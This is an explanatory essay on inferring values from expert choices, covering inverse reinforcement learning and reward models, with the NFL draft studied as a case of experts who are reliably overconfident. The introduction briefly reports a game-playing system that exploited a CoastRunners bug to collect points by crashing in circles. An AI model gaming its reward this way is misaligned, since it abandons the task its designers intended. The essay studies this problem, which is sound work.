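# Learning values from expert choices when the experts are reliably overconfident

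## How a system learns values from expert choices

Learning values from expert choices is a way to give an AI system a goal that nobody can write down. The goal in chess is easy to write down, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most tasks have no such simple scoring rule. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrow the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, a task with no ready scoring rule. Hand-written rules can also produce unintended behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners that found a bug that let it collect points by crashing around in circles, so it never finished the course.

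A system can instead learn by watching people who are good at the task. A revealed choice is something a person picks or pays, which an observer treats as evidence of what that person values. From enough of these choices, a system can infer the experts' goals, as long as the experts choose roughly what serves those goals. If they consistently misjudge in one direction, the system mistakes the error for something they want. The player draft of the US National Football League (NFL) is a good place to study this problem because experienced people make expensive choices, the results are public, and the teams appear to overpay for early picks.

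### From choices to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of an expert's actions, and looks for the reward function that would explain them. A reward function is a numerical statement of goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system is given this function and finds by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

A driver can take two roads to work. The hill road takes 18 minutes and the flat road takes 20, but on most mornings she takes the flat one. If she cared only about time, she would usually take the hill road, so the system infers that she dislikes the hill. It estimates how strongly she dislikes it from how often she takes the hill road anyway. To convert that frequency into a strength of dislike, it needs a model of how people choose.

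The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts as the standard description of an expert. It assumes that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, and exp is the exponential function. Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes a now and acts as well as possible from then on, so it depends on the reward function. The sum is over every action a′ open to her in s, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter, β (beta), measures how closely her choices follow reward. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she takes the best action approaches one.

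If reward is counted in minutes, β is 0.5, and the hill bothers her as much as 4 extra minutes of driving, then the hill road is worth −22 to her and the flat road −20, and the formula gives her about a 73 percent chance of taking the flat road. IRL reverses this calculation. If she takes the flat road on 731 of 1,000 mornings, the system takes the logarithm of the odds, which is about 1, and divides it by β to get an advantage of 2 minutes for the flat road. The flat road is 2 minutes slower, so the hill must bother her as much as 4 extra minutes of driving. Rawat and Rust describe a team that applied the same idea to Google Maps, inferring travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improving route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

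A reward model gets at goals through comparisons. A doctor sees two answers to a patient's question about chest pain, one advising an ambulance and one advising an appointment next week, and marks the better one. From many thousands of such marks, developers train a model to give any answer a score, so that the answers doctors prefer score higher. The score then serves as the target for further training of the chatbot. Underneath sits the same choice formula with only two options in it. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

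$$P(\text{the doctor picks } A) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(A))}{\exp(\beta\, r(A)) + \exp(\beta\, r(B))}$$

The system infers how much better A is from how consistently doctors choose it, without asking them to rate the difference. At β = 1, if doctors choose A 73 percent of the time, the system infers that A's value is one point higher than the alternative's.

AI developers now pay many experts for their judgement. Recruiters advertise 400 dollars an hour for civil rights attorneys, 170 for condensed matter physicists and up to 120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than 4 million dollars a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In medicine, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that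 more than 260 physicians gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years, and that their work helped shape how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician. If those physicians share a tendency to read too much into symptoms, the product's advice can reflect it.

### Copying actions and pursuing goals

A system can also use an expert's recordings without inferring any goals. In imitation learning, it learns which action the expert takes in each situation and copies it. This works well on the driver's usual route. But if the flat road closes and she has never driven the detour, the recordings contain nothing to copy. A system that has inferred how much she wants to avoid hills can still compare any two roads in any town.

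Rawat and Rust cite an example of this from Fu and colleagues in 2018. A simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to walk by a form of imitation failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A system working from an inferred reward learned to crawl instead.

The other reason to learn an expert's goal is to outperform the expert. A good copy of a driver drives about as well as the driver, but a system that has the driver's goal can search for actions no expert has tried. In chess, reinforcement learning systems that had the true reward and practised against themselves surpassed the best humans and the best earlier chess programs. Armstrong and Mindermann cite both outperforming people and transferring to new environments as motives, and add that a reward function can be easier to interpret than a long list of what to do in each situation.

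Because a learned reward also guides behavior in new situations, a wrong reward does more harm than copying the expert directly. A system that copies an overconfident expert repeats the expert's mistakes in roughly the situations where the expert made them. If the system instead learns a reward that treats a mistake as a goal, it will look for new and more effective ways to make that mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, the process, including beliefs and biases, that turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Boltzmann rationality is one guess about p. It assumes that the person has accurate beliefs and plans well, with some random slips. When that guess is wrong, the error carries over into the inferred reward. They prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone how much of it is due to the reward and how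 much to the planner.

### Random error and systematic error

Random slips do little harm once there is enough data. Some mornings the driver misses her turn and ends up on the hill road. With ten mornings of data, the system's estimate of 4 minutes could easily be off by 2 or 3 minutes. With 1,000 mornings, it will usually be within about a quarter of a minute, because the formula already accounts for slips and their effects average out.

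A second driver does not mind hills at all, but he wrongly believes that the hill road takes 22 minutes and never looks at the clock. He values the hill road at −22 and the flat road at −20, so he also takes the flat road on 73 percent of mornings. The system uses the true times, so it infers that he dislikes a hill as much as 4 extra minutes of driving, when the correct figure is zero. Observing a million more mornings would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong figure.

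*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives a more familiar example: someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model can predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. The paper also presents a model that allows for temptation by giving nearby treats extra pull. In one simulated case, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that makes no allowance for temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The paper's model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. That is a modest lean from three observations, and the researchers had to know what kind of bias to put into the model.

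Comparisons have the same weakness as demonstrations. Pooling the choices of hundreds of doctors cancels out individual quirks, but not a misjudgement they all picked up in medical school. The more experts agree that one option is better, the larger the gap a reward model puts between the two options' scores, so a mistake has more effect when more experts share it.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

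Overconfidence, broadly defined as trusting one's own judgement more than its record warrants, can be this kind of systematic error. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that psychologists had been using the word for three different things.

Overestimation is thinking too well of one's own performance, as when a student believes she got five quiz answers right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly ranking oneself above other people, as when she guesses that she got the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain of one's beliefs. When people give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the length of the Nile, the range contains it less than half the time.

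Of the three forms of overconfidence, overprecision matters most for learning from experts, partly because it is the most consistent. Moore and Healy show that people tend to underestimate their scores on easy tasks and rank themselves too low on hard ones, but are rarely less certain than they should be. Overprecision also directly affects how much experts will give up for what they choose. A football team might trade three picks for one prospect because it trusts its scouting report too much, even if it doesn't think it is cleverer than its rivals.

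### Why forecasts should move towards the average

How much trust does a scouting report deserve? Suppose scouts rate college players out of 100, with an average of 50. A player with a rating of 90 is probably very good. He probably also had some luck: the scouts caught his best games, or his opponents were weak. The talent goes with him to his next team and the luck does not, so players with ratings of 90 will, as a group, perform closer to the average than their ratings. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a sound forecast allows for it in advance:

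$$\text{forecast} = \text{average} + k \times (\text{rating} - \text{average})$$

The number k measures how reliable the ratings are. It is the share of a difference in ratings that shows up, on average, as a difference in results, so k is 1 for perfect ratings and 0 for worthless ones. Moore and Healy use a formula of the same form for quiz scores, in which the best estimate lies between what a person expected beforehand and the signal they then received.

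If k is 0.25, players rated 90 and 70 should get forecasts of 60 and 55. An overprecise scout uses a larger share, k-hat, which is the reliability he assumes. If his k-hat is 0.75, he forecasts 80 and 65. He expects a 15-point difference between the two players when he should expect 5, and his team will bid based on the larger difference.

### The draft as a test case

In the NFL draft, teams take turns choosing players who are new to the league, nearly all of them from American universities. In each of the seven rounds, with minor exceptions, the team with the worst record in the previous season picks first and the champion picks last. A player can sign only with the team that chose him. Teams may trade their picks, and these trades show how much they value choosing early. *The Loser's Curse* (Massey and Thaler, 2013) gives the example of a team that trades the 4th pick for the 12th and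 the 31st. The league also caps the total that a team can pay its players in a year, so a team that spends more on one star has less to spend on everyone else. This salary cap rose from 34.6 million dollars in 1994 to 128 million in 2009. In the seasons that Massey and Thaler studied, a smaller cap within it limited spending on new players.

Teams watch players for years, in the same game they will play as professionals, yet predict their success less well than one might expect. In their first five years, first-round picks have more seasons without a start (15.3 percent) than seasons that end in selection for the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game (12.8 percent). Massey and Thaler also found that a player turns out better than the next one chosen at his position 52 percent of the time, on a measure such as games started. This doesn't make scouting worthless, since the two players are typically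 only seven picks apart and a wider gap might well show more. But a team faces a similar comparison when it trades up to get a particular player.

Scouts can be expected to overrate such evidence for two reasons. Massey and Thaler point to research in which experts grew more overconfident as they gathered more information, and teams gather more as the draft approaches. Teams also employ scouts because they think scouts can tell good players from great ones, and a scout who pulled every forecast towards the average would be admitting that he has trouble doing so.

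Suppose a developer trains a system on decades of these trades and puts it in charge of a team's draft. Teams give up a lot for early picks in these trades, but the players' later results suggest the picks are not worth it. The teams may be misjudging the picks, or they may want something that games started do not measure. Should the system imitate the teams, correct for their apparent error, or ask the team what it wants?

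## Comparing what drafters pay with what they get

Testing whether NFL teams give up too much for early picks requires measuring what they give up and, separately, what the players they choose turn out to be worth. Massey and Thaler (2005) measured both in *Overconfidence vs. Market Efficiency in the National Football League*, and they refined the method for their 2013 paper. Researchers could use the same method to audit expert choices in any field where experts give something up for what they choose and the results later become visible.

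They use the 2004 draft to illustrate the problem. The San Diego Chargers had the first pick and used it on the quarterback Eli Manning. The New York Giants, who picked fourth, wanted him too. They could draft Philip Rivers, whom most people considered the second-best quarterback, and swap him for Manning, but they would have to add the 65th pick and two picks from the 2005 draft. Or they could move down to seventh, receive the 37th pick in return, and expect to get the third-best quarterback, Ben Roethlisberger. Choosing Manning would therefore leave them with four fewer picks than choosing Roethlisberger. Manning would also cost more in salary, since first picks had historically earned about 60 percent more than seventh picks on their initial contracts. The Giants traded for Manning, on terms in line with earlier trades for the first pick.

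### What a pick costs

The price of a pick has to come from trades like this one. In the September 2012 manuscript of their paper, Massey and Thaler start with 1,078 trades from 1983 to 2008. They drop 663 that include players as well as picks, and 7 with apparent reporting errors. Of the rest, 314 involve only picks from the current year's draft. They leave out one of these because it would change the results dramatically by itself, and including it would have made early picks look even more expensive. To the other 313 they fit a curve:

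$$v(t) = \exp\left(-\lambda\,(t-1)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here v(t) is the price of the pick at position t, as a fraction of the price of the first pick. λ (lambda), estimated at 0.146, sets how fast the price falls. β, estimated at 0.698, sets the shape of the fall, and because it is below one, the price drops fastest at the top of the draft. This β is unrelated to the rationality parameter β in the Boltzmann model. To estimate λ and β, the researchers assume that both sides of every trade have equal value and find the curve that comes closest to making this true.

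A team that trades the 4th pick for the 12th and the 31st gets slightly less than the going rate. For the 4th pick, t − 1 is 3, and 3 to the power 0.698 is about 2.15. Multiplying by 0.146 gives 0.31, and exp(−0.31) gives the pick a value of about 0.73. The same steps give 0.46 for the 12th pick and 0.21 for the 31st, or 0.67 together. A pick early in the third round would make up the difference.

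Teams give up about half as much for the 10th pick as for the first, and about a fifth as much for the 32nd, the last in the first round.

### What a player is worth

Those prices could be right if the first player chosen were good enough. To check, Massey and Thaler needed to put a dollar value on performance. New players' pay is a poor guide because, in the years they studied, it depended mostly on how early a player was picked. Veterans' pay is a better guide because they can negotiate with any team, and every team has seen them play as professionals. The correlation between pay and performance was 0.73 for players in their sixth to eighth years and 0.55 for players in their first five.

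Massey and Thaler therefore collect 3,014 seasons of veterans' pay and look at how each player had performed over the previous five years. They put every past season in one of five categories: out of the league, on a team without starting a game, starting some games, starting at least 14 of the 16 games, or selected for the Pro Bowl. Then they estimate how much each category adds to a player's pay. In simplified form, the model is

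$$\log(\text{pay}) = a + \sum_n b_n h_n + \text{position} + \text{year}$$

where a is a constant, h_n measures how much of the player's recent record falls in category n, and b_n measures how strongly that category raises pay. The last two terms adjust for the position he plays and how long he has been in the league. Recent seasons count more. A season from two years ago has 65 percent as much influence as the latest one, and a season from five years ago has 18 percent.

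The model accounts for 59 percent of the variation in veterans' pay. Its estimated values, in 2008 dollars, are about $0.9 million for a season without a start, $1.9 million for a season with some starts, $4.8 million for a season as a regular starter and $8.2 million for a Pro Bowl season. These are averages across positions, and quarterbacks earn over 50 percent more than players at the next best-paid position.

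This step assumes that teams pay veterans roughly what they are worth, which there is some reason to doubt. A team should pay for what a player will do next, but Massey and Thaler found that past performance explained salaries much better than predictions of future performance did. Mispricing veterans would make early picks look bad only if it undervalued players chosen early more than players chosen late. When the researchers added a player's original draft position to the model, it had a small effect on veterans' pay and did not change the later results.

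### What the team keeps

A drafted player's surplus value is what his performance is worth to the team minus what the team pays him. Massey and Thaler calculate it for 17,155 player-seasons between 1994 and 2008, covering drafted players in their first five years. (Their January 2011 manuscript has 17,998, and some other figures also differ between versions.) The data include players who fell out of the league.

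The average drafted player costs 1.04 million dollars a season and performs at a level worth 1.70 million, which leaves the team a surplus of 0.66 million. The average surplus is 1.02 million in the first round and 1.17 million in the second, where picks are far cheaper. The medians are further apart, at about 463,000 and 763,000 dollars.

Surplus rises through most of the first round while the price of a pick falls. A pick near the end of the round costs about a fifth as much as the first pick but brings about 1.2 times as much surplus. By this measure, the first pick is the least valuable in the round.

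The scouts have skill. The first player chosen performs best on average, and performance declines steadily through the draft. But pay declines faster than performance among the early picks, so a team that picks first gets a better player but keeps less of the value he produces.

If teams cared only about surplus and judged it correctly, the prices of any two picks, i and j, would be in the same proportion as the surplus they could expect from them:

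$$\frac{v(i)}{v(j)} = \frac{E(S_i)}{E(S_j)}$$

Here E(S_i) is the average surplus of players taken with pick i. In the trade above, the 4th pick should yield roughly as much surplus as the 12th and 31st together. But surplus rises through most of the round, so the 4th pick probably yields less than either of them alone. The team that moves down could roughly double its surplus.

A mismatch between the two sides of this equation does not show which side is wrong. Stephen Bronars argued in 2004 that the trades were rational and that the league's stars were underpaid. Massey and Thaler could test this because they also had data on how the players performed. They warn that the exact dollar amounts depend on how they built the model, although the general shape does not. Their pay data also leave out some of the cost of releasing a player early. That cost is probably highest for top picks, who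 get large signing bonuses, so the true surplus at the top may be even lower.

Massey and Thaler also checked whether teams that gained surplus in trades went on to win more games. They estimate that from 1997 to 2008, a team one standard deviation better than average at trading won only about a quarter of a game more per season, a result that barely reached statistical significance. In the last four of those years the estimated effect was 1.5 wins, which is a lot in a 16-game season. They point out that teams that trade well may also be well run in other ways.

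A simpler check needs no dollar values. A player has a 52 percent chance of turning out better than the next one drafted at his position, who is typically taken seven picks later. A team choosing blindly would be right 50 percent of the time. On the price curve, a team moving up seven places to the first pick has to add 43 percent of the first pick's value. That is a lot to give up if the advantage is only 52 to 48. However, the 52 percent figure covers all rounds, and teams may be better at telling players apart at the very top, where the price of moving up is highest.

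### Why the researchers expected teams to overpay

Massey and Thaler predicted that teams would overpay before they had the results, because several known biases lead people to overpay. People fail to pull their forecasts towards the average, and they become overconfident as they get more information. Massey and Thaler describe a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave people a patient's psychological file in four stages and asked them to predict the patient's behavior. Their accuracy barely changed, but their confidence rose dramatically. NFL teams also gather information over time, following some players from their first year at university and giving almost all prospects extra physical and mental tests in the final months before the draft.

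Competition adds the winner's curse. Suppose 32 teams each estimate how good a player will be, and their estimates are right on average. The team willing to give up the most for him has probably overestimated him, so it tends to give up too much unless it allows for this.

Teams may also misjudge one another. In an experiment on the false consensus effect, students who expected a woman to join the US Supreme Court within a decade guessed that 63 percent of students expected the same. Students who did not expect it guessed that 35 percent did. Similarly, a team that loves a player may assume that its rivals love him too, and trade up for someone it could have had by waiting. Teams may also fear that they would regret passing on a future star.

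The result was stronger than the researchers had predicted. They had expected surplus to fall through the first round, though less steeply than the price, but it rose. They acknowledged that they could not attribute this to any one bias, because so many biases would push the result in the same direction. The cause matters for a system that learns from these trades. An overconfident team exaggerates the difference between two players, so the system should shrink the team's forecasts. But a team with false consensus may judge both players correctly and be wrong only about what its rivals will do.

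### Picks borrowed from next year

Teams also trade this year's picks for picks in later drafts. When Massey and Thaler include these trades, for a total of 407 trades, they estimate that teams discount future picks by 136 percent a year. At that rate, teams value a pick in next year's draft at 42 percent of the same pick today.

Much of this seems to come from a rule of thumb that a team gains a round by waiting a year. A team that gives up a third-round pick this year expects a second-round pick next year. In their 2011 manuscript, Massey and Thaler found that 26 of 35 trades of one current pick for one future pick followed this rule. The rule produces a very high discount rate because picks one round apart differ greatly in trade value. On the slightly flatter curve they fit to all 407 trades, the 48th pick is worth about 2.3 times as much as the 80th. A team that trades this year's 80th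 pick for next year's 48th therefore earns a return of about 130 percent for waiting.

A system that took these trades at face value would conclude that teams care very little about next season. That could be true of some people who make the trades. A general manager who expects to be fired if the team loses this year has little use for next year's picks, even if the owner would prefer to keep them. Or the managers may simply be following the rule. Massey and Thaler could not tell whether the impatience came from the owners, their employees or both.

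The discount rate has fallen since the 1980s. Nathanson (2023), in *Exploring the Evolution of the NFL Draft Pick Trade Market Over Time*, fitted a similar model to 856 trades from 1983 to 2023. The rate was 179 percent in the first ten years, and its later decline was uneven because few trades involve future picks.

### The Chart

Teams agree closely on the rates at which they trade picks, largely because they use the same table of values. Mike McCoy, an engineer who was then a part-owner of the Dallas Cowboys, created the table in 1991. It gave the first pick 3,000 points and every later pick fewer. He based it on some of the trades that teams made between 1987 and 1990. According to Massey and Thaler, he wanted only to describe how teams had been trading, and did not try to work out what the picks should be worth.

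The table became known as The Chart, or the Jimmy Johnson chart, after the Cowboys' coach. The Cowboys used it in a series of trades and won three Super Bowls, the league's championship game, in the 1990s. Staff members who moved to other teams took The Chart with them. The television network ESPN posted a version online in 2003.

A shared list makes trading easier. McCoy compared it to a price sticker on a loaf of bread and told Massey and Thaler that, with a standard list, "nobody gets skinned." Between 1983 and 2008, the gap between actual trades and The Chart halved and the number of trades tripled. Nathanson found the same trend over a longer period, with the typical trade moving from about 14 places away from the fitted price curve in 1983–1992 to about 6 in 2014–2023. The 33rd Team's *Jimmy Johnson's Draft Trade Value Chart Set Standard, But Is Clearly Outdated* (2023) describes teams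 negotiating by phone, each knowing the other was looking at the same chart.

Hundreds of trades by dozens of experienced managers fit one curve almost perfectly, but this agreement may not be evidence that the prices are right. If the managers are all using the same list, their trades mostly repeat the judgements of the few teams whose trades McCoy used in 1991.

A simple calculation shows how much information this loses. Suppose that each trade misprices picks by an error with variance σ², and that a share c of this variance comes from the common list. The error in the average of n trades then has variance

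$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

If the errors were independent, c would be zero and averaging 100 trades would cut the variance to a hundredth. If half of the variance comes from the list, 100 trades are only about as informative as 2 independent ones, and adding more hardly helps. Training a reward model on these trades would increase its confidence in the prices because the trades agree, even though most of that agreement comes from copying.

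The Chart also makes each trade weaker evidence of what the manager thinks. A manager who trades a pick for less than its listed value can expect criticism from fans and the press, and perhaps from the owner. A manager who privately thinks The Chart overvalues the first pick may therefore still refuse to trade it for less, and his trades would look the same as those of a manager who believes in The Chart.

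Smart teams can't easily push the prices down, either, because nobody can sell a draft pick short. In a stock market, an investor who thinks a share is overpriced can borrow it and sell it, hoping to buy it back for less. In the draft, only the team that holds the first pick can profit from its high price by selling it. That is usually the worst team in the league, so the best-run teams rarely get the chance.

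### After the 2011 pay cut

In 2011 the league and the players' union agreed on a new pay scale that made early picks much cheaper to sign. PFF, a football analytics company, compares the contracts of two first overall picks. Sam Bradford signed for 78 million dollars in 2010, with 50 million guaranteed, and Cam Newton signed for 22 million in 2011. Cheaper contracts leave the team more surplus, so the change could have removed the mismatch that Massey and Thaler found.

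Massey and Thaler thought it had not. In their 2012 manuscript, they say that the pay cuts fell mainly on the top three to five picks and were small compared with the effects they had measured. But only one season had been played under the new rules, so they could not yet know how players drafted under those rules would turn out.

Later data support them. In *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, Brill and Wyner (2024) repeated the analysis on data from 2013 to 2023 and again found that top picks bring less surplus on average than later first-round picks, while trade prices still fall steeply. Open Source Football (2023) also found the same pattern under the new contracts. Its results resemble those of the analyst Timo Riske, who in one study measured performance by the wins a player adds, so the pattern does not depend entirely on counting starts and Pro Bowls.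 That matters because Duquette and Cebula, in *The Economics of the NFL Draft*, argue that Massey and Thaler's input data were flawed, and make new estimates from standardised player statistics. A further out-of-sample test, by Avery, Brill, Massey, Meers and Thaler, does not seem to have appeared yet.

It is less clear whether teams changed what they give up for picks in trades. Nathanson estimates that the 33rd pick traded for 36 percent as much as the first in 2005–2014 and 30 percent in 2015–2023, so teams gave up relatively more for early picks. That could be a sensible response to cheaper contracts. But the history of these trade values is uncertain. Nathanson puts the 10th pick at 71 percent of the first for 1984–1994, while Massey and Thaler put it at 44 percent for 1983–1992. The estimates may differ partly because Nathanson includes trades for future picks.

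In the largest recent study of how drafted players perform, published in *The Sport Journal* in 2026, Shaffer and Shaffer examined 2,544 players drafted from 2011 to 2020. They averaged each player's PFF grades, which rate players out of 100 based on every play, over his first four years. Their headline result, which is easy to misread, is that these grades have almost no correlation with the value that teams put on picks. They report a coefficient of 0.014 for the Johnson chart and 0.043 for rookie pay.

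One would expect those coefficients to be near zero even if scouts were fairly good at picking the better players first. Shaffer and Shaffer correlated the change in price from each pick to the next with the change in grade. Players taken one place apart should differ very little, while luck can easily move the average grade of the ten players taken at a given pick by 3 points. When the researchers compared whole rounds, the grades did differ between rounds, except between the fourth and fifth.

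Shaffer and Shaffer's comparison within the first round is more informative. They found no difference in grades between the top, middle and bottom thirds of the round, and their data favoured equal over unequal performance by a factor of 8.5. Yet even under the new pay scale, the 10th pick earns a little less than 55 percent as much as the first, and the 30th about 31 percent. If performance is roughly level and pay falls this fast, surplus must rise through the round, though Shaffer and Shaffer do not calculate it. This argument depends on the grades, which put all positions on one scale, although good quarterbacks are worth far more to a team than good players elsewhere. Shaffer and Shaffer also had to invent scores for players who barely played, such as 35 for one whose team had released him.

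Two high-school football players also judged the 29 trades of picks in the 2021 draft. They decided that the team moving down had won 19, the team moving up had won 4, and neither had won the other 6. This is weak evidence. The judges did not know which team had moved up, but they could see the pick numbers and might have guessed.

The surplus pattern has held up under two pay systems and several measures of performance. Brill and Wyner accept the pattern but reject the conclusion that teams are irrational, because that conclusion depends on what teams want from their picks.

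## Testing whether the drafters want something else

Brill and Wyner argue that general managers may want a chance at one extraordinary player, who could do more to win them a Super Bowl than several good ones. Together, the quarterbacks Tom Brady and Patrick Mahomes won seven of the ten Super Bowls from 2014 to 2023. A manager may knowingly give up surplus for the best chance of finding a player like that. If so, a system that "corrected" his trades would stop him from getting what he wants.

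### Average value and the chance of a star

Suppose an early pick has a 10 percent chance of producing a star worth 20 percent of the salary cap, a 40 percent chance of a good player worth 6 percent, and a 50 percent chance of someone worth nothing. A later pick has a 1 percent chance of the star, a 50 percent chance of the good player, and a 49 percent chance of nothing. On average, the early pick is worth 4.4 percent of the cap and the later one 3.2 percent. Even if two managers agree on these chances, one who cares about averages should value the later pick at 73 percent of the early one, while one who cares only about stars should value it at 10 percent.

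To apply this idea to the draft, we need the whole range of outcomes at each pick. Brill and Wyner measure a player's outcome, Y, as his average yearly pay on his second contract as a share of the salary cap. The second contract is the first that he can negotiate with other teams.

Many drafted players never earn a second contract worth much, so the model has two parts. An earlier version of the analysis, Brill and Wyner's *Exploring the discrepancy between NFL draft expected value curves* (2024), describes them:

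$$P(\text{bust} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 x)}} \qquad\qquad Y \mid x, \text{not a bust} \sim \text{Beta}(\mu(x), \phi(x))$$

Here x is the pick number. A bust is a player whose second contract pays no more than 0.5 percent of the cap. α₀ and α₁ set how the risk of a bust changes through the draft. The Beta distribution is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its average is μ(x), and φ(x) measures how tightly outcomes cluster around that average.

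Both the average outcome and the spread around it are largest at the top of the draft and shrink quickly. An early pick therefore has a much better chance of producing an extreme success than a comparison of averages would suggest. Suppose a manager counts a player as elite if Y is above some threshold r, and counts everyone else as worth nothing. Relative to the first pick, he should value pick x at

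$$v_{\text{elite}}(x) = \frac{P(Y > r \mid x)}{P(Y > r \mid 1)}$$

A higher threshold makes this curve steeper, because the most extreme successes come almost entirely from the earliest picks. In the 2025 revision of their main paper, Brill and Wyner match actual trade prices most closely when r is 19.7 percent of the cap. Eight of the 65 quarterbacks in their data reached that level, and no player at any other position did.

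This is an extreme way to value players, since it treats a dependable starter as no better than someone who never plays. In the earlier version, Brill and Wyner also try gentler, S-shaped scales that give good players partial credit. The resulting price curves are steeper than the one for average performance but less steep than actual trade prices. When they also subtract each player's pay from his value, the later first-round picks are barely better than the first on both the gentler and the all-or-nothing scales, so most of the surplus pattern disappears.

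### One trade, judged by two goals

In 2013 the Miami Dolphins gave up the 12th and 42nd picks to get the 3rd. Brill and Wyner evaluate the trade in both ways, setting the value of the first pick at 1:

| Measure | Picks 12 and 42, which Miami gave up | Pick 3, which Miami received |
|---|---|---|
| Average surplus | 2.40 | 1.02 |
| Chance of an elite player | 0.639 | 0.893 |

The second row counts a player as elite if his second contract takes up at least 17.8 percent of the cap, the share taken up by quarterback Jared Goff's second contract. (One sentence in the paper reverses the direction of Miami's trade, but the figures match the real trade.) Miami gave up more than twice as much average surplus as it received, but came out 40 percent ahead in the chance of an elite player. A system that had learned to pursue surplus would have refused this trade, while one that had learned to pursue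 elite players would have accepted it.

The example supports the elite explanation less than it seems to, partly because Miami gave up unusually little for the 3rd pick. On Massey and Thaler's market-value curve, that pick is worth about 0.79, and the two picks Miami traded for it are worth about 0.60 together. Any measure that closely follows market value will make such a trade look good for Miami.

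Miami also used the pick on Dion Jordan, who was not a quarterback. The 0.893 figure is an average over the kinds of players teams take with the 3rd pick, and almost all the chance of a contract like Goff's comes from quarterbacks. Once Miami had settled on Jordan, its chance of getting an elite player in this sense was far lower.

### A threshold chosen to fit the prices

Brill and Wyner arrived at the threshold of 19.7 percent by trying different thresholds and keeping the one that best fitted the prices it is supposed to explain. They did not first work out how good a player must be to transform a team and then check whether that threshold fitted the prices. If teams had overpaid for early picks even more than they do, a higher threshold would probably have fitted those prices too.

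The best threshold also changed between versions of the work. In 2024, Brill and Wyner found that a threshold of about 15 percent matched the market closely. Only 16 players in their data had reached it, about 0.57 percent of those drafted. So few players reach either threshold that the estimated chance of finding one with, for example, the 25th pick depends heavily on the assumed shape of the Beta distribution.

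The result is still informative. The best fit was at a level reached by a handful of the league's best-paid quarterbacks, when it could have been at one that any regular starter reaches or one that no player has ever reached. A manager could sensibly want one of those quarterbacks above all else, so steep prices alone do not prove irrationality.

Brill and Wyner don't claim to have shown that managers think this way. They grant that overconfidence could produce the same prices, and that the match could be a coincidence. The scout described earlier forecasts 80 and 65 for two players when he should forecast 60 and 55. He thinks the second player is 19 percent worse than the first, when the true figure is 8 percent. His prices will fall too steeply even if he has no special interest in stars.

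The elite goal also doesn't suit every team. Zilberman and Brill (2024), in *Expected value curves don't tell the full story*, an early form of the argument, note that a team that already has an elite player to build around may have different needs. This suggests a way to test whether teams pursue elite quarterbacks. If they do, teams that already have one should be more eager to trade down, and teams without one should do most of the trading up.

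### Making superstars worth more

Readers of early drafts suggested that Massey and Thaler's method might undervalue superstars, but Massey and Thaler doubted it. A football team has 53 players, 22 of whom start, so one player can't dominate as he might in basketball. Great players also come from all over the draft, from Peyton Manning at the first pick to Tom Brady at the 199th. And their method already places a high value on excellence. A player in the top 1 percent counts for more than twice as much as one at the 94th percentile, who counts for twice as much as one at the 72nd.

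Massey and Thaler also tested the objection directly by raising the value of superstars, the roughly seven players a season who make all three all-star teams recognised in the league's labour agreement. When they raised it by 50 percent, surplus still rose through the first round, by about $22,000 a season with each later pick, compared with about $25,000 in the original analysis. When they doubled it, surplus rose by about $16,000 per pick. If that trend were linear, superstars would have to be worth three or four times their market value before surplus stopped rising, while the price of a pick falls by about four-fifths over the round.

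In another check, they raised the value of every player by 50 percent, in case the salary cap holds down pay throughout the league. Surplus then did fall by about 20 percent from the start of the first round to the end. Undervaluing players could therefore explain part of the gap between prices and surplus, but an error of that size would leave most of it unexplained.

These tests work well against the claim that superstars are worth somewhat more than teams pay them, but less well against the claim that a manager values only superstars. Such a manager doesn't care about the surplus from ordinary good players, and adding 50 or 100 percent to a superstar's value does not capture what he wants.

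### Trading down 8,526 times

Massey and Thaler ran another test that needs no dollar values. For every first-round pick from 1991 to 2004, they found all the pairs of later picks that a team could have traded it for, meaning pairs worth 90 to 100 percent of its value on The Chart. This gave them 8,526 possible trades. For each one, they compared how the players drafted with the picks on each side of the trade performed over their first five seasons.

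On average, trading down would have brought a team 5.4 more starts per season. The gain was reliable at 31 of the 32 first-round positions. Teams generally would not have lost all-star players by trading down, either. Pro Bowl selections showed no reliable change at 20 positions, rose at 9 and fell at 3.

Two players can be expected to start more games than one, so Massey and Thaler also compared the original player with only the better of the two replacements. The better replacement beat the original player on either starts or Pro Bowls, without doing worse on the other, in 48 percent of cases, while the original player did the same to the replacement in 40 percent. Trading down therefore did slightly better even for a team with only one place to fill, without counting the second player or the lower pay.

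This is the best evidence against the idea that teams are buying stars, but it depends on Pro Bowl selection being a good measure of a star. The Pro Bowl takes players from every position, so an all-star guard, who blocks for the quarterback, counts as much as an all-star quarterback. A team could trade down, keep the same expected number of all-stars and still lose most of its chance of finding a quarterback like Patrick Mahomes.

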